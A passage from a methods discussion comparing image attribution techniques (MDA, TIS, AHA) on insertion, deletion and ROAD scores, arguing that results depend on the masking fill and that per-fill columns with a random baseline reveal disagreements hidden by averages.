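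MDA searches for the attribution with the best insertion and deletion scores. It clearly beats TIS on the test its inventors used but loses to TIS on ROAD, although both columns use the same 5,000 images. MDA's attributions are probably fitted to both the fill and the classifier. AHA optimises the same two scores, yet it also came first on ROAD, so its lead there doesn't come from exploiting a constant colour or a blur. However, ROAD shares the logic of the tests AHA optimises for, and the white circle revealed a fault that doesn't show up in any of these columns.

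Reporting scores for several fills can show that a result doesn't depend on any one of them, but it can't rule out a fault they share, such as a visible mask outline or an advantage for compact masks. When the fills give conflicting results, the conclusion depends on the fill, and the comparison doesn't show which result to trust.

An average over fills can also hide disagreement between them. In an invented example, one method scores 0.60 with black, 0.60 with the average colour and 0.30 with blur, while another scores 0.48 with each. The averages are 0.50 and 0.48, so the first method appears slightly better, although it scores much lower with blur. A separate column for each fill would show this, and each column should include the score of a random ranking.
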